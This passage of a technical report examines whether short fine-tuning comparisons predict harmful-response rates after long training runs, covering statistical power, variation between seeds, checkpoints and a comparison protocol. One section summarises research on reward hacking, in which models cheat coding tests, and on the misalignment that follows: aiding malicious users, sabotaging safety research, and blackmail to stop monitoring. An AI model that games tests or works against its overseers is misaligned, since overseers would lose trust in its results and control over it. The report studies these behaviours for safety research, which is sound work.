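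There are good reasons to doubt that model size explains all of this. Kumar and colleagues trained each model in the size comparison only once. In their main experiment, which had three runs per method, the gap on the 8B model was 24.8 points, but standard DPO's harmful response rate on one benchmark had a standard deviation of 10.3 points between runs. The 8B model also came from a different developer than the two smaller ones, so the removal of its safety training may have differed. Gaps also varied among models of similar size. The reduction was 8.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 7.7 for Yi 1.5 9B, far less than for Qwen3 8B.

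#### Less data and existing safety training

The amount of data mattered for Qwen3 8B as well. The table shows harmful response rates averaged over three benchmarks, from one run each.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all data | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Curriculum, 50% of data | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Curriculum, 75% of data | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Curriculum, all data | 11.4% | 4.0% |

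Half of the data was enough for the curriculum to work on Llama but not on Qwen, where the rate fell by 42 points from 46.0% when the data doubled. Kumar and colleagues do not report standard DPO with half of the data, so it is unclear whether the ranking reverses. If standard DPO's rate for Qwen was below 46.0% with half of the data, a pilot of that size would have led to the wrong choice of method.

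In another experiment, on a dataset about four times as large, the curriculum again won on both models, by 35.3 points for Qwen and 6.6 for Llama. With Qwen, the curriculum trained on half of this dataset beat standard DPO trained on all of it.

The gap nearly disappeared when Kumar and colleagues started from the original models, with their safety training intact. The largest change on any benchmark was Llama's fall from 6.7% to 3.8%. These models had little room to improve, so the experiment cannot show whether the curriculum would protect them during later training on other tasks.

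### Prompt wording and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour abruptly when the model discovers a way to cheat. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), using models they trained on coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning.

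Misalignment on the researchers' tests rose sharply when a model learned to cheat. The trained models cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. The researchers then changed the training system prompt to present cheating as acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting. This reduced final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the models still cheated more than 99% of the time.

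Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it with LoRA on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat. They did five runs with each wording, and each run lasted only 24 steps with a batch size of four.

The misalignment score was the average of ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models that cheated under the ordinary prompt had final scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that cheated under the inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had not learned to cheat.

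The two prompts lead to different levels of misalignment only after cheating begins, so a team that stopped both runs earlier would see no difference and might conclude that wording is irrelevant. The number of steps doesn't reliably predict when cheating will begin. Jose and Stastny first trained some models on invented documents that described cheating favourably, and nearly all of those models began to cheat within 10 to 15 steps. Models without this preparation learned to cheat more slowly and less reliably.

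Comparing the prompts at the same training step could favour the wrong one. An inoculation prompt may make a model start cheating sooner. Midway through training, the inoculated model might already be cheating while the other still looked honest, even though the other would end up more misaligned. Comparing the models when they cheat equally often would be fairer.

In the runs that began with the invented documents, misalignment stayed flat with further training once the model cheated on every attempt. The training method updates the model using differences in reward between several responses to the same problem, and there are no differences when every response cheats successfully. Misalignment might not level off in a longer run with new tasks or new ways to cheat.

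#### Does the wording always help?

Jose and Stastny note that the UK AI Security Institute, in a replication, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models tested. One of Jose and Stastny's own inoculation prompts also worked unreliably after training on the invented documents, which is surprising because the documents and the prompt both presented cheating as acceptable.

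The documents increased misalignment. After learning to cheat, the models trained on them had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, and every one of these runs scored higher than every run that started without the documents. A test before reinforcement learning would have suggested that the documents had worked, because the models expressed the intended positive view of cheating, even when challenged. This is perhaps the best example in safety of an early measurement being misleading about a later result.

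In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters using an extra sentence in the prompt. The models cheated almost every time with that sentence, but almost never when the researchers removed it after training. A team that tested only with the training prompt would have rejected the method.

### Large models and full training remain untested

Most controlled safety comparisons use LoRA on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A few experiments used larger models, but none compared objectives while training all the weights. Jose and Stastny trained a 70B model with LoRA for only 24 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models with more than 200 billion parameters, also with LoRA, but they compared datasets and checkpoints, not objectives. Qi, Guo and their colleagues trained all the weights in some experiments, but on open models with 7 or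 8 billion parameters.

Full fine-tuning could change when training objectives start to differ in their effects on safety, since Guo and colleagues found that it damaged safety much sooner than LoRA did. Kumar and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their curriculum, because full fine-tuning gives a model more capacity to overwrite what it learned from the curriculum.

Also, nobody has published a test of whether the safest model after SFT is still the safest after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues compared the two stages only on maths. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues lasted 7,400 steps, several times as long as the longest run in the six-objective experiment, but they measured only maths and coding. Running a standard set of harmful requests on saved checkpoints from such a run would take very little compute compared with 100,000 GPU-hours of training.

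## What can a short comparison show about a long run?

A short comparison can show a large difference in safety between two recipes, but it can rarely show that they are equally safe, because most tests use too few harmful requests and too few training runs. Even a precise result holds only for the budget tested. Studies of how well small experiments predict large ones are fairly encouraging, but none of those found for this report measured safety. A team that needs a ranking for a long run can do better than a single pilot by testing at several budgets and checking the trend on a longer run.

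### How many harmful requests a test needs

The StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 harmful requests. Suppose a model answers 9% of them harmfully, which is close to the attack success rates (ASRs) that Vennemeyer and colleagues report for GSM8K. The standard error of that figure, using a formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{313}} \approx 0.016.$$

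A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.2 percentage points, to either side, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 12%.

Comparing two recipes takes more requests, because both measurements have errors. If each recipe gets its own set of $n$ requests, the number needed per recipe is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. For ASRs of 8.5% and 9.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.164 / 0.0001, or roughly 13,000 requests per recipe. The table shows other differences around an average ASR of 9%.

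| True difference (points) | Requests per recipe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 510 |
| 3 | 1,420 |
| 2 | 3,210 |
| 1 | 12,900 |
| 0.6 | 35,700 |

The last row shows the gap between ORPO and inoculation prompting at 800,000 tokens. With 313 requests per recipe, a team could detect a difference as small as 6.4 points with 80% power. Half as many requests would be enough at 50% power, but the team would then miss a real difference of that size half the time.

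The formula assumes independent requests, one answer to each, a judge that makes no errors and a single trained model per recipe. If both models answer the same requests, a team can instead analyse the difference on each request, which removes the error that comes from some requests being easier to refuse than others. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores would cut the number of requests needed from 13,000 to about 6,500. For pass-or-fail outcomes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, which uses only the requests on which the models disagree. If model A alone fails on 14 requests and model B alone fails on 8, the test shows that the difference could easily be due to chance.

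Sampling several answers to each request also helps. In Miller's 198-question example, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But more answers cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Wrapping each of 313 requests in five jailbreaks gives 1,565 answers, but they are not independent, because a model that refuses a request in one form will often refuse it in another. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading test three times too small.

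Comparing many recipes also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six objectives make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally safe, testing every pair at a 5% error rate would produce an average of 0.75 false differences at each budget. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

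### Why a tie does not establish equal safety

Vennemeyer and colleagues cite overlapping confidence intervals as partial support for their claim that objectives are similarly safe at small budgets. But any test with few enough requests will produce overlapping intervals, even if the objectives differ in safety.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, such as two points. It calls the recipes equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies between −2 and +2. (The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.)

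With 313 requests per recipe and ASRs near 9%, this interval extends 3.8 points to either side, so the recipes would fail the test even if their measured ASRs were identical. If their true ASRs are equal, the team would need about 3,500 requests per recipe to have an 80% chance of passing with a two-point margin, and about 14,000 with a one-point margin.

Two recipes can differ measurably and still be equivalent in practice. If the difference is 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 1.6, one recipe is probably safer, but by less than the team cares about. If the interval runs from −3 to +4, the team has learned very little, although many papers would report that result as "no difference".

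### Variation between training runs

These calculations cover only the error that comes from the requests. Training again with the same recipe also produces a different model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety can vary between such runs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca, using LoRA for five epochs. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested every checkpoint on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

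The spread was largest when Llama was trained on Dolly for four epochs: it fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a nine-point range across five seeds suggests a standard deviation of just under four points. The typical standard deviation is probably lower, because this was the most extreme case and some of the spread came from randomness in the answers.

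Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, and these varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked twice to insult a group of foreign students, the same Llama model scolded the user once and complied once. Sampling temperature controls how random the answers are. The average harmfulness of the Llama models was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but temperature had no clear effect on Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one Llama run could have reached the opposite conclusion. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get steadier scores because users may run the model at a higher one. Miller also advises against it because it changes the behaviour being tested.

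Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the links they give lead to the base versions. If they used those, the models had little safety training to lose, and the spread could differ for a well-aligned model. It would not necessarily be smaller, since standard DPO varied even more between runs on one benchmark in Kumar and colleagues' curriculum experiment.

A confidence interval over requests leaves out this variation, however many requests the team uses. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs and $S$ is the number of runs per recipe, the margin of error on a difference is roughly

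$$1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\tau^2}{S}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}.$$

The table applies this to an ASR of 9% and an assumed $\tau$ of two points.

| Runs per recipe | 313 requests | 1,500 requests | 13,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.1 | ±5.9 | ±5.6 |
| 5 | ±5.1 | ±3.2 | ±2.6 |
| 20 | ±4.7 | ±2.4 | ±1.4 |

*Margins in percentage points.*

With one run per recipe, raising the number of requests from 1,500 to 13,000 barely helps. Five runs with 1,500 requests each are much more informative. Detecting a difference of one point would require thousands of requests and dozens of runs. The margins for five runs are also slightly too narrow, because a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is uncertain. Welch's t-test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also points to, allows for this by using a multiplier larger than 1.96.

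As a control, Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, with the same settings. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, so most of the increase came from the content or format of the data, not the fine-tuning process itself. A team could add one such run to its comparison to see how much its training setup alone changes safety.

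### Checkpoints and completed runs

Saving checkpoints from one long run takes the least compute of any way to measure safety at many budgets. But a checkpoint differs from a completed run of the same length, because most training programs lower the learning rate during a run, often along a cosine curve that falls from a peak to nearly zero. At step 400 of a 6,400-step run, the learning rate is still 99% of its peak, whereas a completed 400-step run has finished its decay. Summed over the first 400 steps, the learning rate in the long run is also about twice that in the short run. Both models have seen the same number of examples, but the checkpoint's weights have probably moved further from their starting values and have not had time to settle.

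O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, provide some evidence that the learning-rate schedule affects how much instruction-following ability a model loses during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 8B on a customer-support task for eight epochs, once with a decaying learning rate and once with a constant one. Held-out loss was nearly the same (0.14 and 0.13). But on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 0.39 with the decaying rate and 0.15 with the constant one, compared with about 0.78 before fine-tuning.

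They conclude that the decay recovers much of the lost ability. However, the constant-rate run had a much higher total learning rate, so it may have done more damage. The comparison used only one pair of runs and did not test refusals. If refusals behave the same way, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run would look less safe than a completed run that had trained for just as long, and part of any late recovery would come from the learning-rate schedule.

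The cleanest solution is to train a separate run to completion for every budget, as O'Neill and colleagues did in their main study of one, two, four and eight epochs. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), a paper on pretraining, uses fewer training steps by keeping the learning rate constant in one long run and branching off a short cooldown wherever a finished model is needed. Separate runs of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps take 3,100 steps in total, while one 1,600-step run with branches takes 1,900 if each cooldown lasts a fifth of its budget. However, the branches share most of their training, so a chance event early in the run affects all the later budgets, and the team still needs to repeat the procedure with several seeds.

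### Matching recipes by steps, accuracy or KL

Recipes can be compared after the same number of steps, at the same task accuracy, or at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Which basis is used can change which recipe looks safest. The invented data below cover three recipes at three budgets, with errors small enough to ignore.

| Recipe | Steps | Task accuracy | KL | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
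| A | 400 | 55% | 0.05 | 7% |
| A | 800 | 62% | 0.10 | 8% |
| A | 1,600 | 70% | 0.20 | 13% |
| B | 400 | 70% | 0.10 | 9% |
| B | 800 | 75% | 0.20 | 14% |
| B | 1,600 | 78% | 0.40 | 20% |
| C | 400 | 62% | 0.20 | 10% |
| C | 800 | 70% | 0.40 | 12% |
| C | 1,600 | 75% | 0.80 | 17% |

*Invented data.*

After 800 steps, recipe A is safest, with an ASR of 8%, against 14% for B and 12% for C. At 70% accuracy, recipe B is safest, because it reaches that accuracy in 400 steps with an ASR of 9%, against 13% for A and 12% for C. At a KL of 0.20, recipe C is safest, with an ASR of 10%, against 13% for A and 14% for B.

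Recipe B is the best choice for a developer who needs a model that solves 70% of the problems. Recipe A does best at equal steps mainly because it learns slowly. Comparing recipes at equal steps is right if the run length is fixed, or if the question is how safety changes with the budget. Recipe C does the least damage for a given distance from the starting model, which could interest a researcher but doesn't make it the best choice for the developer.

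The GSM8K results have the same problem, because at the largest budget the ORPO model was much less accurate than the model trained with inoculation prompting. To compare them at equal accuracy, the ORPO model would have to be paired with an inoculated model from a shorter run. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue more generally for tying safety comparisons to capability.

Whether two recipes match in performance depends on how performance is measured. In the epoch study by O'Neill and colleagues, held-out loss was lowest after about two epochs and had risen by 40–120% on the harder tasks by the eighth. Over the same period, task scores from a language-model judge held steady or improved, while IFEval scores fell in about half of the cases. Two recipes with the same held-out loss could therefore have very different task scores, and vice versa.

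Using the same settings for every recipe can also make a comparison unfair. When the same researchers compared the optimisers AdamW and Muon, Muon worked best at about a third of AdamW's best learning rate, so AdamW's best rate was much too high for it. When each optimiser used its own best rate, the trained models did the task about equally well, and the Muon models kept more of their general ability to follow instructions. Vennemeyer and colleagues used one learning rate for all six objectives, which may have suited some better than others. A fairer comparison would first tune the learning rate for each recipe.

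### How well small experiments predict large ones

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether results from small models predict which pretraining dataset will work better in a larger one. The study pretrained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. The dataset that gave better results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion for about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

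The smaller models also trained on proportionally fewer tokens, so this experiment changed both model size and training length. A 150-million-parameter run used about 2% of the compute of a full one. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better than ranking the datasets at one small size, even though such a ranking cannot predict when curves will cross. Checkpoints from partway through a run predicted the winner as well as completed small runs that used the same compute. This suggests that a checkpoint can give the right ranking even if its scores are misleading, as long as every recipe is at the same point in the same schedule.

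Predictions were better when the datasets differed widely and repeated runs differed little. Safety comparisons are therefore harder, because objectives often differ by only a few points and repeated runs can vary by as much. If two recipes truly differ by two points and $\tau$ is also two points, one run of each ranks them correctly only 76% of the time, even if each model is measured perfectly. Five runs of each raise this to 94%. These figures apply to the budget tested, and the order could still change with longer training.

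A finer measure than accuracy can make small models more useful for comparing datasets. On two coding benchmarks, small models solved so few problems that their accuracy was almost useless for predicting which dataset was better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability the models gave to the correct answer, they predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time. The probability of a refusal might be a similarly useful measure for safety, but this would need testing, since the method did not help on two maths benchmarks.

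Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, report a higher success rate for an easier question: how to find any near-best split of up to 15,000 examples between SFT and a second stage of DPO or reinforcement learning. They chose a split using the smallest model in a family and then tested it on larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. The chosen split reached at least 95% of the larger model's best performance in 94.3% of cases, and at least 90% in 97.1%.

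The 10% tolerance partly explains this success. It made 55–75% of the possible range of splits acceptable on most tasks, so a random choice would often have worked too. The same tolerance would be too loose for safety. If the best recipe avoids harmful answers to 91% of requests, even a recipe with 95% of that performance would avoid them on only 86.5%, so the ASR could rise from 9% to 13.5%.

The small and large models also trained on the same number of examples, so the study tests whether small models predict the results of large ones, but not whether short runs predict the results of long ones. Wang, Verma and colleagues excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from their scaling analysis because the results were noisy and sometimes fell as the budget grew, so the analysis provides little evidence about the shortest runs.

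O'Neill and colleagues found that a LoRA learning rate of 10⁻³ was close to the best for Qwen3 and Llama models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and it also worked for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The best number of epochs stayed near two when they increased the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples. They judged these settings by the loss on held-out examples, and the learning rate with the lowest loss may not produce the safest model.

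*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget itself, with less reassuring results. It compared preference data from people and from language models at budgets of $100 to $1,000, and also tested $13,000 of human data. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget they shared. But for two of the three models, $13,000 of human data gave better results on helpfulness than any tested amount of synthetic data. On summarisation, human data never caught up. For Qwen2.5 7B, 230 human examples lowered the win rate of its summaries from 0.41 to 0.20, while 10,000 examples raised it to 0.52. Any pilot costing up to $1,000 would have suggested that human data made this model's summaries worse.

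| Study | What grew | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | Model size and tokens | Right for about 80% of pairs | Knowledge, reasoning, coding, maths |
| Wang, Verma and colleagues | Model size | Within 5% of the best in 94.3% of cases | Maths, instructions, summaries, helpfulness |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Model size, examples, epochs | Best learning rate and epochs nearly constant | Loss, task scores, instruction following |
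| Banerjee and colleagues | Spending on data | Human data overtook synthetic in two of six cases | Win rates |

None of the four studies tested whether models answer harmful requests. The helpfulness scores and IFEval come closest, but a model can become more helpful by refusing less. Until a similar study measures safety, a team has to check its own safety predictions.

### A protocol for two recipes

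Suppose a team wants to choose between recipes A and B for a run of 25,600 steps. The team could use the following procedure to check whether it can trust a ranking from short runs.

1. Tune the learning rate for each recipe separately, using task accuracy and a quick safety test.
2. Train five runs of each recipe to completion at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, with a new seed for each run.
3. Test every model on the same 1,500 harmful requests, on jailbroken versions of them and on 500 harmless requests that sound alarming. Record task accuracy, KL and the probability of refusal as well, and read some of the answers to catch judge errors.
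4. Use these results to predict the difference in ASR at 6,400 steps, and write the prediction down.
5. Train three new runs of each recipe for 6,400 steps and compare the result with the prediction.

The team should choose one test in advance, here the direct harmful requests, and base its conclusion on that test. Otherwise, three tests at six budgets would give it 18 chances to find a difference by luck.

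A reasonable rule is to trust the predicted ranking at 25,600 steps only if the difference at 6,400 steps has the predicted sign, its 95% interval excludes zero and it is no smaller than at 1,600 steps. The safer recipe must also remain safer at equal accuracy and not do clearly worse on the other tests. The 6,400-step runs test a prediction over a fourfold increase in length from 1,600 steps, so they give some support for predicting over another fourfold increase, but would give much less for a run fifty times as long.

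The table shows how this could turn out, again assuming a standard deviation of two points between runs. The margins use the larger multipliers needed for samples of only five and three runs.

| Steps | ASR, A | ASR, B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2% | 8.0% | −0.2 ± 3.7 |
| 200 | 8.5% | 8.9% | +0.4 ± 3.8 |
| 400 | 9.0% | 10.1% | +1.1 ± 3.8 |
| 800 | 9.8% | 11.9% | +2.1 ± 3.9 |
| 1,600 | 10.7% | 14.6% | +3.9 ± 4.0 |
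| 6,400 | 12.5% | 20.8% | +8.3 ± 5.9 |

*Invented data.*

None of the short budgets shows a clear difference between the recipes, but the gap widens each time the number of steps doubles. If it keeps growing by 1.8 points per doubling, as it did between 800 and 1,600 steps, it will reach 7.5 points at 6,400 steps. If it grows in proportion to the number of steps, it will reach about 16. The team therefore predicts that B will be 7 to 16 points less safe than A. The longer runs show a gap of 8.3 points, so A is the better choice if it also passes the other checks.

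If the gap at 6,400 steps had been only one point, the team would have no basis for ranking the recipes. It also couldn't call them equally safe, because a margin of 5.9 points is too wide for any useful equivalence test. It could add more runs, or choose a recipe for other reasons and monitor safety closely during the long run.

#### What the protocol costs

The short runs take 31,000 steps and the 6,400-step runs take 38,400. Before any learning-rate tuning, the total is 69,400 steps, or 2.7 times the length of the team's planned run. The team could answer the question directly by training both recipes at full length with three seeds, but that would take 153,600 steps, so the protocol saves a little over half of those steps. For a planned run of only 6,400 steps, the protocol would save nothing, and the team should compare full runs.

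This protocol costs little to run on small models. Wang, Verma and colleagues estimate that training costs from $0.00002 per example for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model to $0.0003 per example for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. With a batch size of 16, the whole protocol would cost between about $22 and $330. Fine-tuning through a company's service costs more. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to train GPT-4o-mini for five epochs on 14,624 Alpaca examples, and $37.95 for the same number of longer Dolly examples. GPT-4o-mini also became safer after this training, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards, so a comparison on OpenAI's service would partly measure those safeguards.

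Testing adds about 196,000 answers from 56 models, and a judge has to score every answer. The team can reduce that number by sending the jailbreaks and harmless requests only to models from the three largest budgets. Dropping the shortest runs, those of 100 and 200 steps, would cut the training by less than 5%.

The protocol is not feasible for a reinforcement-learning run of 100,000 GPU-hours, like the longest by Khatri and colleagues. A team could apply it to a smaller model, but would then have to assume that the ranking holds across both model size and run length. It would be safer to treat the long run as the final test. The team would decide beforehand what rise in ASR would stop the run, then save a checkpoint at each doubling and send it the same harmful requests.
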